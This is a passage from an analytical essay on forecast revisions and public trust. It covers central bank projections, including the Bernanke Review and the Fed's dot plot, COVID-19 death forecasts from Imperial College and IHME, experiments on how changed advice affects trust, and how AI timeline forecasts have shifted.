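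The conclusion that credibility is harder to rebuild than to lose is also less secure than it sounds. It is based on the finding that people departed from the equal-weights benchmark about five times as far for the worsening bank as for the improving one. But the improving bank's 64% is not far below the 71% for a bank that had been accurate all along, so one very good year seems to have repaired most of the damage. Participants also saw a finished record on a screen instead of watching a bank lose their trust and try to win it back, and they had lost no money because of the bank's forecasts.

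### What an explanation added

In the last part of the experiment, 679 people saw the worsening bank's next forecast together with a short written statement. One group read only a general description of what a central bank does, ending with a reminder that forecasts are never perfect. A second group also read that the bank's forecasts had been too low over the past year and that its best guess was that inflation would fall next quarter. Four more groups read all of this and also that the errors came from either the pandemic and its supply shortages or the bank's own decision to keep interest rates too low for too long, and that the bank had forecast either better or worse than its peers.

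| Added to the general description | Gain in weight (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Admission and outlook | 30 |
| Plus outside cause, better than peers | 28 |
| Plus outside cause, worse than peers | 23 |
| Plus the bank's own mistake, better than peers | 21 |
| Plus the bank's own mistake, worse than peers | 21 |

Two plain sentences produced as large a gain as the longer explanations. The standard error of each gain is about 8 points, so the differences between the five groups could easily be chance. The paper's estimates show clear gains in both groups that read an admission of a worse record than other forecasters, which contradicts the claim in its introduction that such an admission wiped out the benefit. A bank that blamed itself did about as well as one that blamed the pandemic, which should encourage forecasters to admit mistakes they are tempted to leave out.

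The gain of 30 points probably overstates the effect of the two sentences. People who read only the general description relied on the bank less than those who read nothing, perhaps because the text distracted them, so part of the gain may only have offset this loss. The experiment also can't show whether the admission or the outlook produced the gain, because no group read one without the other. The invented bank never revised a forecast for the same quarter, so the results concern recovering from inaccuracy and apply to revisions only by analogy.

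Professional investors seem to pay attention to a central bank's forecasting record too. McMahon and Rholes studied 72 Bank of England Inflation Reports published between 1997 and 2015. Yields on British government bonds moved more in the 24 hours around a report if the bank's forecasts had been more accurate than its own average for three quarters running. A single good quarter had no clear effect. An earlier study by Paul Hubert found that the accuracy of central banks' forecasts did not explain their influence on private forecasters, so the question is not settled.

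The kind of forecast also matters. In *Coordinating expectations through central bank projections* (2021), Fatemeh Mokhtarzadeh and Luba Petersen put people in a simulated economy where their own forecasts of output and inflation helped determine what happened. Some groups saw the central bank's projections of output and inflation, which made them less likely to extrapolate from the past. Others saw its projections of the interest rate, which had little effect because people found it hard to work out what a given rate implied for inflation. When the bank made larger errors, it lost significantly more credibility if its projections were more complex. People can forgive a miss more easily if they understand what the forecast meant, though in this experiment they may just have had more trouble using the complex projections.

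In research on British and Swedish central bank forecasts, similarity between successive forecasts raised credibility in one period and lowered it in another, so it remains unclear how steady a bank's forecasts should be. Steadiness may reassure people in quiet times and look like stubbornness when the economy is changing fast, but this explanation is a guess.

### The Bernanke Review

The Bank of England's forecasts did badly when inflation surged after the pandemic, and in 2023 the bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to examine how it made and used them. The Bernanke Review, published in April 2024, found that the forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks and British forecasters had done about as badly. Several of its twelve recommendations concerned out-of-date software and models. Those about communication were mainly meant to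 stop people reading too much into a single central forecast.

The bank's central forecast was conditional on interest rates following the path that financial markets expected, which the committee might think was wrong. In November 2022 markets expected the rate to peak at about 5.25%. On that assumption, the bank forecast inflation far below its 2% target within a few years, which was an indirect way to tell investors that they expected too many rises. The committee also said directly that the peak was likely to be lower than markets expected. Inflation was more persistent than the committee expected, and the rate reached 5.25% in August 2023. Anyone who had chosen a mortgage based on the committee's statement would have done better to rely on the market path.

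Bernanke's review recommended that the bank give the central forecast less prominence and publish alternative scenarios beside it. A scenario might show inflation and interest rates if energy prices rose by half, or if wages kept growing quickly. People could then see in advance how the committee would probably respond, and if the scenario came true, a change of course would not look like a broken promise. The review also advised the bank to drop its fan charts, which used shaded bands to show the range of likely outcomes, because they conveyed little to the public. It left for later the question of whether the committee should publish its own forecast of interest rates.

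The bank accepted the recommendations and has acted on them gradually. In May 2025 its quarterly report set out two scenarios, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. Since November 2025 the minutes of each rate decision have included a short statement by every committee member, so readers can see who would need to change their mind for the decision to change.

Scenarios also have drawbacks. Readers can pick the one they like and treat it as the forecast, so the bank may appear to break several promises instead of one. A bank that publishes three paths can also claim afterwards that it foresaw whatever happened, unless it attaches probabilities to them. And if Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen are right about complexity, publishing more conditional figures could make the bank lose more trust when it errs. It is too early to know whether the British public understands revisions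 better, because the new format has not yet been tested by a large, unwelcome one.

### The Federal Reserve's dots

The Federal Reserve goes further than the Bank of England and publishes rate forecasts by its own policymakers. Four times a year since 2012, each policymaker has marked where they think the interest rate should be at the end of each of the next few years. Their marks appear as anonymous dots on a chart called the dot plot, published in the *Summary of Economic Projections* alongside forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation. The dots are meant to be Delphic, recording 19 individual opinions without committing anyone to them, but investors treat the median dot as something close to a plan.

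Kevin Warsh, who became chair in May 2026, wants to change this. He did not submit a dot for the June chart, which left it with only 18, but he encouraged his colleagues to keep submitting theirs (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*). He also set up a task force to review the Fed's communications and said he would not be surprised to see a new framework by the end of the year (Saphir, 2026). The task force's leaders are Peter Fisher of the University of Washington and two former central bank governors, Arminio Fraga of Brazil and Mervyn King of Britain (Federal Reserve, 2026, *Communications*). Warsh said the projections would continue at least until the task force recommends otherwise (American Banker, *'We have a task force for that'*).

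For now, the Federal Reserve still publishes the dots. It released a new set (Federal Reserve, 2026) after its meeting of 15 and 16 September, at which the committee raised the rate. The set again had no dot from Warsh, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Dots Say What Warsh Would Not* (2026). In *I Was Wrong About Kevin Warsh*, Brooks (2026) noted that the median dot showed two rises in 2026 and read this as the signal of a series of rises, perhaps one a quarter for two more quarters. Even Brooks, an economist who writes about markets for a living, read a set of individual forecasts as a schedule.

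Warsh mainly objects that policymakers come to treat their published forecasts as commitments and so react too slowly to new data. Mahedy (2026), in *Way Too Early Takes on the October FOMC Meeting*, agrees that officials were "becoming cornered by their publicly released forecasts", but calls Warsh's handling of the change a masterclass in poor management. Policymakers in this position face the same pressure to look consistent that Falk and Zimmermann found in Bonn.

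Recent history gives the objection some support. Money and Banking's *Warsh's Communications Dilemma* (2026), which argues for keeping the dots, describes how annual core inflation, which excludes food and energy, rose from 1.4% in December 2020 to 3.5% by mid-2021. Policymakers raised their median forecast at meeting after meeting, but it remained behind inflation. They did not raise the rate until March 2022, and in 2022 and 2023 their forecasts erred in the opposite direction. A median forecast can move repeatedly in the same direction, which looks like smoothing, even when no individual forecaster smooths. The inflation of 2021 also surprised private forecasters who had no policy to defend. We therefore can't conclude from the lag alone that publishing the forecasts caused it.

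The policymakers of 2026 do not look trapped by their forecasts either. Between March and June, as a war with Iran pushed up fuel prices, they raised their median forecast for year-end inflation from 2.7% to 3.6%. Of the 18 who submitted dots in June, nine expected to raise the rate by the end of the year, eight to hold it and one to cut it. Warsh said his colleagues did not feel bound by their forecasts, which he joked had come in "with pencils, you know, those kind with the big erasers". If he is right about that, the dots are doing less harm than he has argued.

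Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, argues more simply that the Fed has forecast badly for some time and that its dot plot is more trouble than it is worth. Poor accuracy is a good reason to put less weight on the dots, but it is a weak reason to hide them, because policymakers will go on making forecasts and investors who cannot see them will have to guess.

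The better argument for publishing the dots is that they help people work out how the Fed will respond to news. If investors know that higher inflation will bring higher rates, borrowing costs start to rise before the Fed acts. Money and Banking concedes that the dots do this badly now. A policymaker who marks a higher rate may expect more inflation, or may just want to fight the same inflation harder, and the chart doesn't show which. Money and Banking proposes linking each dot to the same person's economic forecasts, which the Fed already collects but withholds for five years, and adding names.

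Bernanke (2025), in *Improving Fed communications*, argues that the dots give little idea of why the outlook has changed since the previous set, because the assumptions behind each one are hidden. The dots also draw attention to the most likely path and away from the uncertainty around it. Bernanke would keep them but add a forecast by the Fed's staff, with scenarios, so that guidance could depend openly on what the economy does. Money and Banking objects that nobody who votes on rates would be responsible for the staff's errors, so Congress would not know whom to hold to account. To address this objection, Michael Bordo, Andrew Levin and Mickey Levy would have the committee write the scenarios itself.

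Most people who follow the Fed for a living want to keep the dots, but their support is lukewarm. In Brookings' *Grading Fed communications* (2026), a survey from March and April, 60% would keep the dots, 19% would abolish them, and 56% found them useful or extremely useful. Only 52 of the 291 people approached took part, and people whose work includes interpreting the dots have an interest in keeping them. In the same survey, 56% had a clear or mostly clear sense of how the Fed would respond to changes in the economy, down from 66% in 2024 and 80% in the survey before that. They answered before Warsh took over, so his silence cannot explain the decline. The Fed published the dots throughout this period, and they did not prevent the decline.

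Evidence from Norway supports publishing rate projections. A study by the country's central bank, cited in Ambler's *An Unwise First Step From the New Chair of the Fed*, found that doing so had reduced market volatility and brought expectations closer together. However, the bank was assessing its own policy, and Norway is a small country with a single official projection, whereas the Fed publishes 19 anonymous dots.

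The Fed will also have fewer occasions to correct a misunderstanding. Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, says the committee will vote on rates seven times in 2027 and six times a year from 2028, instead of eight. William English, a former head of the Fed's monetary affairs division, told the Times that communication matters more as the gap between votes grows. Donald Kohn, a former vice chair, warned that markets cannot adjust in advance to worries that the Fed never voices. A central bank that publishes no forecast avoids revising one in public, but its next decision can then surprise markets more than a revision would have.

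## Epidemic forecasts: revised projections and changed advice

An epidemic forecast often becomes less likely to come true when people believe it, unlike a central bank's inflation forecast, which becomes more likely to. If a government hears that hundreds of thousands of people will die and orders everyone to stay at home, far fewer die. The original figure then looks absurd to anyone who has forgotten that it assumed no such order.

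During the COVID-19 pandemic, people often confused three kinds of change. Only the first, a new forecast, is a forecast revision. It gives a new figure for the same event under the same assumptions, perhaps because the virus turns out to spread faster. The second is a change in conditions, such as a lockdown, which means a different conditional forecast applies. The forecaster may have published both forecasts on the same day. The third is a change in advice, such as telling people to wear masks. Advice may change because a forecast has changed, but also because hospitals have found more beds or shops have more masks to sell.

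### Imperial College's figures for Britain

On 16 March 2020 the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson and colleagues published Report 9, the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team's *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020). They predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything about the virus, and about 250,000 under partial measures that would slow the epidemic without stopping it. The next day the *Daily Telegraph* reported on a "jaw-dropping press briefing", according to *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?*

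The report also gave much lower figures for a stricter policy. It combined isolating the sick, quarantining their households, social distancing for everyone, and closing schools and universities. Distancing and closures would start when the number of new COVID-19 patients in intensive care passed a weekly threshold, and stop when it fell to a quarter of that. R is the average number of people each infected person infects at the start of the epidemic. These are some of the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team's estimates of deaths over two years:

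| R | No action | All measures, starting at 60 intensive care cases a week | All measures, starting at 400 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 5,600 | 26,000 |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 6,900 | 31,000 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 8,700 | 39,000 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 12,000 | 48,000 |

Britain went into lockdown on 23 March. Two days later Ferguson told MPs that deaths would probably not exceed about 20,000 and could be substantially lower. He attributed this figure to the report of 16 March (Report 9) and said that it assumed "effectively a lockdown" (transcript, House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks*, 2020). *Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities* also gives 20,000 as Report 9's best estimate for the full set of measures.

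Some American media reported a retreat. The Federalist's *The scientist whose doomsday pandemic model predicted armageddon* (2020) described Ferguson as "now retracting his modeling". The Washington Times (2020) called the testimony a "startling turnaround" and attributed it to new data, citing an Oxford study that suggested half the country might already have been infected. Ferguson had rejected that study at the same hearing. His team had data from Italian villages where researchers had swabbed every resident, and infections there were far less common than the study implied.

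Ferguson replied on Twitter the day after the hearing. According to the Washington Examiner's *Imperial College scientist says 500K coronavirus death projection in UK remains unchanged* (2020), he said he still estimated up to about 500,000 deaths without controls, and that the virus now looked slightly more transmissible than it had before. The Washington Times also reported his denial on 28 March.

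The forecast for each condition had hardly changed. The supposed 96% cut came from comparing the old figure for no action with the figure for a lockdown. Journalists were careless, but the mistake was easy to make because the press had given the 510,000 figure so much attention that many readers had probably never heard of the lower ones.

Ferguson was right that he had not retracted anything, but the lockdown forecast turned out too low. The official British death toll passed 20,000 in late April and 40,000 in early June. His remark to MPs had also been firmer than the report, which projected as many as 39,000 deaths under all the measures at the central value of R if the government waited longer to act. According to Imperial College London's *Neil Ferguson talks modelling, lockdown and scientific advice with MPs*, he told the committee in June that his team had assumed about two-thirds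 of infections arriving at the border went undetected, when the true share was closer to 90%. They had also expected care homes, where about half of the deaths occurred, to be better protected.

Nobody can check the 510,000 in the same way, because every country took some action. Imperial researchers later estimated that lockdown had saved 470,000 lives in the UK by 4 May (NIHR Imperial BRC, *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, 2020). This estimate comes from the same group and again compares the real outcome with an epidemic that people did not try to avoid, so it does not independently confirm the forecast. Even without orders, many people would have stayed at home once the hospitals filled up. When a warning leads to action, the forecaster can therefore never prove that it was right, although the actual death toll can show that they underestimated deaths under the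 new policy.

### The revision that did happen

Ferguson described a real revision at the same hearing, which made the outlook worse. On 1 March, modellers, doctors and health service analysts had met to estimate how many hospital beds the epidemic would require. They expected about half of the patients who needed help breathing to manage without invasive ventilation, which only a critical care unit can provide. About ten days later, evidence from Italy and Britain showed that this was too optimistic, and the estimated need for invasive ventilation roughly doubled.

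This new forecast contributed to a change in the scientists' conclusions. A 9 March paper for the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) had favoured using only some of the possible measures, because stricter ones could lead to a large second wave once they ended. A week later, Report 9 concluded that partial measures were unlikely to work. At the peak, patients would need about eight times as many intensive care beds as the country had, so even doubling or tripling the health service's normal capacity would not be enough.

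By 25 March the health service had more than doubled its estimate of how many beds it could add. Ferguson said that with these extra beds, demand under partial measures would have been about three times capacity instead of eight times. He was "reasonably confident" that hospitals would cope nationally, but only because the country had both the extra beds and a lockdown.

Within a month, the forecast of demand had risen, the scientists had changed their view of which policy could work, the government had adopted that policy, and the number of beds had increased. A newspaper reader who knew only that the coverage was alarming in mid-March and reassuring at the end of the month could reasonably have concluded that the modellers had changed their minds about the virus.

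### The American forecast that kept moving

The best-known forecast in the United States changed often. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington first published it on 26 March 2020 and updated it every few days. In *Covid-19*, a news report in the *BMJ*, Dyer calls IHME's model the one that the White House cited most and gives its initial forecast as 90,000 American deaths. The later figures below come from IHME (2020), its other announcements, and reports by CNN, Fox News and GeekWire (*Coronavirus modelers raise projected U.S. death toll*). All are forecasts of total deaths by early August.

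| Forecast published in 2020 | Deaths | Range, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 82,000 | |
| 8 April | 60,415 | |
| Mid-April | 68,841 | 30,188 to 175,965 |
| 17 April | 60,308 | 34,063 to 140,381 |
| 21 April | 65,976 | |
| 22 April | 67,641 | |
| 27 April | 74,073 | |
| 4 May | 134,475 | 95,092 to 242,890 |
| 10 May | 137,184 | 102,783 to 223,489 |
| 12 May | 147,000 | |

The forecast first fell by more than a quarter in a day and then fluctuated. After 17 April, almost every revision was upwards. Under Nordhaus's test, a long series of revisions in the same direction suggests that the forecaster was slow to incorporate new information, though one month of one forecast is weak evidence.

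IHME's early method explains some of the slowness. According to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, IHME began by fitting a curve to reported deaths. It distrusted the standard epidemic models, which simulate how infection passes between people, because they assumed that everyone mixed at random and so predicted millions of deaths. IHME's early curves showed deaths falling about as fast as they had risen, but American deaths stayed at around 1,900 a day for a month. By 6 May the country had reported 69,925 deaths, only about 4,000 fewer than the 27 April forecast had projected by August. At 1,900 deaths a day, the country would reach the projected total in just over two days.

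IHME gave several reasons for the jump on 4 May: new data (people were moving around more), a new condition (31 states were about to have looser rules) and a new method (the team had combined its curve with a model of how the disease spreads). Its announcement did not break down the increase by cause, though IHME's director, Christopher Murray, called the new model "the basis for the sobering new estimate". Dyer's report in the *BMJ* mentions only the reopening and the extra movement, so readers would not have learned from it that the method had changed.

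IHME had not yet applied the new model to Europe, so the European forecasts published that day give a rough idea of how much the method mattered. They rose by between 10% in Spain and 50% in the UK, while the American forecast was about 80% higher than a week earlier. The new method may therefore account for a good part of the American increase, but American states were also reopening, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

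The new central figure was inside the range IHME had published on 17 April, so anyone who had read that range had some warning that such a total was possible. The actual American death toll went outside the range. It had passed 125,000 by 1 July, according to *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking*, and was above 150,000 by early August. The May forecasts were far more accurate than the April ones. IHME would have looked steadier if it had kept its April method, but its forecast would have been useless within days.

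IHME explained its revisions from early on. Manchester Ink Link's *IHME COVID-19 model updated with improving forecasts, including for NH* reproduces an update from the first week of April with a section headed "what has changed and why". The same article shows that IHME compared its first forecast for Washington State with the deaths recorded over the following week, and argued that such comparisons made daily updates critical. Epidemiologists still criticised the forecasts as too optimistic and the method as flawed. Explaining the revisions did not address their objection to the model itself.

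### What leaders did with the figures

President Donald Trump's predictions rose with the model's forecasts. In April he spoke hopefully of fewer than 60,000 deaths. On Monday 27 April he said the toll would probably be between 60,000 and 70,000, and late that night IHME raised its forecast to 74,073 (KFF Health News, *Popular model adjusts forecast to 74K U.S. deaths by August*). After deaths passed 65,000, he told Fox News that the country would lose 75,000 to 100,000 people. Each time he repeated a central figure without its range, he was likely to have to correct it later.

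A government that dislikes a revision can also use another forecast. Dyer describes a presentation from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that predicted about 3,000 deaths a day by 1 June. The government denied that this was what it expected. A White House task force on reopening had reportedly relied on a model by the economist Kevin Hassett, in which deaths fell almost to zero by 15 May. Forecasters can therefore lose influence even if nobody has stopped trusting them, because the government finds a rival forecast more convenient.

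In Britain, ministers heard about scientists' doubts indirectly. Ferguson told MPs that SAGE tried to convey what was known and what was uncertain to its two chairs, the chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance and the chief medical officer Chris Whitty, who then decided how to explain it to ministers. He said that the group did not recommend policies and that ministers weighed the science against the economy and other concerns.

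Evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in November 2023 suggests that a lot was lost at that last step. In a note from May 2020, Vallance described Boris Johnson, then prime minister, as "clearly bamboozled" after a meeting about the models and reopening schools. He told the Inquiry that advisers in other European countries had found that their leaders also struggled with exponential growth. This evidence is about understanding graphs in general, so it does not show how Johnson reacted to revised projections. But a minister who has trouble understanding one curve is unlikely to work out whether the next one differs because of new data or a new policy.

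Whitty told the Inquiry that the government's slogan about following the science had become a burden on the scientists. If ministers say science dictates their policy, the public will assume the science has changed whenever the policy does, even when the real reason is the economy or a shortage of tests.

### Alarm, uncertainty and reversals

In May and June 2020, while IHME was revising its forecasts, Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 American adults to study how people react to epidemic models. (Sarah Kreps is not the Kreps who studied leaders' moral stances.) Some participants read messages that acknowledged the models' uncertainty, while others read messages that ignored it and stressed the worst outcomes, such as an article that called Georgia's reopening an "experiment in human sacrifice".

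Alarming messages about COVID-19 at first raised support for using models to guide policy by 21%, mostly among people who knew less about science, according to Cornell University's *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020). Dolan (2020) reports in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models* that messages admitting uncertainty were less persuasive than alarming ones. But reading about reversals in scientists' predictions was associated with lower trust in science. Kriner concluded that playing down uncertainty can rally people in the short term but do harm later, when new data contradict the message.

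Kreps argued that leaders could acknowledge uncertainty without undermining confidence in science. This is consistent with the result for alarming messages, because a cautious message can be less persuasive than a frightening one without reducing trust. An official who needs people to stay at home this week might still choose the frightening message and risk losing some trust. That loss would be much more harmful to forecasters who have to publish another figure next month.

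The source of a criticism also mattered. Support for using models to guide reopening fell by 13% among people who saw a quotation in which Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, criticized them. Criticism by Republicans had little effect overall and increased support for the models among Democrats. The researchers think people expected Republicans to attack the models and so learned nothing from their criticism. By the same logic, forecasters should worry most about revisions that annoy the forecast's usual supporters.

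For *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults in November 2020 to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. Half read that the vaccine was 60% effective, would significantly drive down infections and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The other half read that it was 50% to 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Both groups then learned that, according to the most reliable research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

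At first, both groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine, although the researchers had expected the uncertain announcement to make a worse first impression. After the contrary research, trust and willingness fell in both groups, and they fell more in the group that had heard the confident announcement (d = 0.34 for both, a fairly small effect). That group ended up trusting the representative clearly less than the other group did, but the final difference in willingness to be vaccinated could be due to chance.

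The range may not explain all of the difference between the two representatives. The new figure of 40% fell outside the range of 50% to 70%, so the cautious representative was wrong too. The confident one had also made two promises, about infections and restrictions. Those promises may have reduced trust more than the missing range did, much as Australian borrowers resented what they took for a promise about interest rates. In addition, the new figure came from other researchers, so nobody in the story revised their own forecast. A representative who announced the lower figure themselves might have kept more trust, or might have looked even less competent.

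Even so, the result is useful to a forecaster because being open about uncertainty did no initial harm, whereas other studies have found that it did. Batteux and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a hypothetical pandemic in which vague statements, such as not being sure how effective a vaccine would be, lowered both trust and willingness to be vaccinated. They suspect that the wording explains the difference, because a range gives people information that a vague statement doesn't.

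Some members of the public later complained that uncertainty had been left out. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. About 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265 people, 91% blamed messages they could not understand, and 61% felt that important information was missing, including information about uncertainties. The survey covered only hesitant people, and they may have held their views for reasons other than the ones they gave. Still, the results suggest that communicators should pay at least as much attention to clarity as to candour.

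### A president's change of position

In early April 2020, the MIT economists Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey tested whether an earlier position makes people discount a new official figure (*When guidance changes*). They showed 1,900 Americans the CDC's latest projection of coronavirus deaths. Before seeing it, a randomly chosen group read statements in which Trump had played down the threat, while the others read neutral statements about the epidemic. Everyone also read statements in which Trump acknowledged the danger.

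People reminded of the earlier position were less likely to revise their own estimate of deaths after seeing the projection, and they reported less trust in the government. The researchers paid people according to their estimates, so the experiment measured reliance as well as stated trust.

Rafkin and colleagues explain the result with a model in which people try to infer the risk from what the government tells them. If a government announced low risk for political reasons in February, its April announcements may also be political, so they contain less information. On this view, it is sensible for people to discount the projection when they cannot tell a politician's motives from an agency's evidence.

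The experiment tested the effects of a politician's inconsistency, while the CDC's projection stayed the same, so it provides little evidence about what forecasters lose by revising. The result may be more worrying for forecasters than a test of revisions would have been, because they can lose influence when somebody else changes position. The researchers acknowledge that the cause is unclear. Participants may have disliked the contradiction between Trump's statements, or just remembered that the early ones did not match what they could see around them.

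### Changed advice and a 98-word warning

Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021), in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, tested changes in advice from health officials and scientists rather than from the president. In October 2020 they recruited 300 people online, 190 in Canada and 110 in the United States. Each read four short passages about masks, distancing, infection without symptoms, and spread by children. In one version the authorities had kept their position, and in the other they had changed it. For example, some people read that officials had advised wearing masks months earlier and still did, while others read that officials had advised against masks months earlier and now recommended them.

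Both accounts of masks could be true, because the advice had changed in the spring and "months ago" could mean before or after the change. The experiment varied which part of this history people were reminded of. On a seven-point scale, those reminded of changes rated health authorities' expertise 0.47 points lower and scientists' expertise 0.44 points lower. They also rated scientists' trustworthiness 0.36 points lower. Their rating of health authorities' trustworthiness was 0.31 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

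Effects on people's plans were less consistent. Canadians reminded of changes were less keen to download a contact-tracing app, scoring 2.41 on a five-point scale compared with 3.16, but Americans showed no such difference. Reminders had no detectable effect on plans to get vaccinated, perhaps because more than 80% of participants already intended to.

In Study 2, with 1,399 Americans in November and December, half the participants first read a 98-word forewarning. It explained that the best evidence available at first may give way to better evidence, so that knowledge is "evolving and improving rather than remaining static". It then asked readers to imagine being a public health authority. Anyone who consistently followed the best science would have to change their recommendations, because the science was changing. The average ratings of health authorities, and people's intention to be vaccinated,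 were:

| | No forewarning, advice steady | No forewarning, advice changed | Forewarned, advice steady | Forewarned, advice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise (out of 7) | 5.30 | 4.91 | 5.01 | 5.09 |
| Trustworthiness (out of 7) | 5.17 | 4.80 | 4.98 | 5.08 |
| Intention to be vaccinated (out of 5) | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.79 | 3.87 |

Reminders of changed advice lowered all three figures when people hadn't read the forewarning, but when they had, the differences between steady and changed advice were small enough to be chance. That is a large effect for 98 words, but the forewarning closed the gap in expertise ratings mostly by lowering the rating where advice had stayed the same, by 0.29 points. It raised the rating where advice had changed by only 0.18 points, which could be chance. People who have just read that good authorities change their advice may question the expertise of one that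 hasn't.

Forewarning raised the authorities' perceived trustworthiness by 0.28 points among people reminded of changes, and the 0.19-point fall among the others was not statistically significant. Where advice had changed, people who read the forewarning also found the authorities less biased and their recommendations more useful. The forewarning therefore helped the authorities' perceived honesty more than their perceived competence, so it suits a source whose users suspect its motives.

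Gretton and colleagues think the text could have worked by leading people to expect change, by presenting change as progress, or by making them see the problem from the authorities' side. Everyone who was forewarned read all of it, so the experiment cannot show which part mattered. The forewarning made people slightly more willing to accept changes in advice (5.89 instead of 5.70 out of 7), but had no effect on whether they saw changes in the science as a good thing.

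A health minister might not get the same result as the study. The forewarning came from researchers, a few minutes before the reminders, and people might dismiss the same words from an official as an excuse. Every change in Gretton and colleagues' passages was also towards greater danger and more caution. People may be more forgiving when an authority relaxes cautious advice, or they may resent having made sacrifices that proved unnecessary. The participants had lived through the real changes for months, so the study did not test whether forewarning helps when people have not yet heard about a change.

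## How AI forecasts have moved since 2020, and why

People who forecast when AI will match human experts have no outcome to check their forecasts against yet, whereas by May 2020 IHME could check its April forecasts against the deaths that had followed. Some of these AI forecasters have revised the same date a dozen times, and anyone judging those revisions has to rely on the reasons given and the pattern of the changes.

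An AI timeline forecasts when AI will reach a defined level of capability, such as doing all office work. A capability forecast predicts the test score or skill that AI will have by a set date, and can usually be checked within a year or two. Forecasters can revise one without the other. For example, AI can beat every forecast of its test scores without changing a forecaster's mind about when it will replace researchers.

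### The record of revisions

One of the first detailed timelines came from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In 2020 Cotra estimated when companies could afford enough computing power to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The median date was about 2050, and a 2022 update moved it to about 2040.

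The research group AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences in 2022 (738 respondents) and 2023 (2,778 respondents). It asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On the forecasting site Metaculus, members of the public forecast when the first general AI system will be announced. The Metaculus dates here come from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that covers AI closely.

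| Forecast made | Source | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI | About 2050 |
| August 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | About 2040 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts survey | Machines better at every task | About 2060 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts survey | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
| Start of 2025 | Metaculus | First general AI system | July 2031 |
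| January 2026 | Metaculus | First general AI system | November 2033 |

The longest series by individuals come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, his colleague at the AI Futures Project. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they call Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The table's entries up to January 2026 come from the project's own history of its forecasts. Its April 2026 dates are the January dates minus the shift of about a year and a half given in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

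| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (reconstructed) | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (reconstructed) | |
| November 2020 | 2030 ("point of no return") | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | | 2035 |
| December 2024 | | 2032 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
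| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's biggest revisions are the least reliable entries. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and the project guesses that this meant a median of 2070. By early 2020 he had raised the chance to 40%, which the project converts to a median of 2050. The apparent twenty-year fall in his median therefore rests on a rise of ten percentage points and a guess about the rest of the distribution.

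The next drop, from 2050 to 2030, mixes two milestones. In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the "point of no return", after which people can no longer change how things turn out, would come by 2030. That point need not coincide with AGI. One of his 2023 statements is about when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. The table shows the direction of his views fairly well, but it is a poor guide to the size of any single change before 2022.

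### New results and corrected models

In 2022, Lifland moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 after AI did far better than he and other forecasters had expected on MATH and MMLU, which test competition mathematics and general academic knowledge. Users find this kind of revision easiest to accept because anyone can look up the scores.

New results can also move a forecast in a direction that looks wrong, because sound forecasters compare the results with their expectations, while newspaper readers usually compare them with last year's. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, lowered the odds of very early automation although progress had sped up. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures this progress by time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon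 had doubled about every 210 days over the long run and every 185 days in 2024, but every 135 days in 2025. But Greenblatt had thought it quite plausible that models would reach an eight-hour horizon by that August, and they had not.

Other revisions came from mistakes in the forecasters' own models. Cotra's 2020 calculation assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for a given result every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, later estimated about eight months for language models, so that assumption alone probably made her original date too late. The AI Futures Project's first model erred in the other direction. According to 80,000 Hours, it did not account for improvements getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and correcting this moved the project's dates one to two years later. Lifland's July 2025 revision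 also came partly from corrections to the model.

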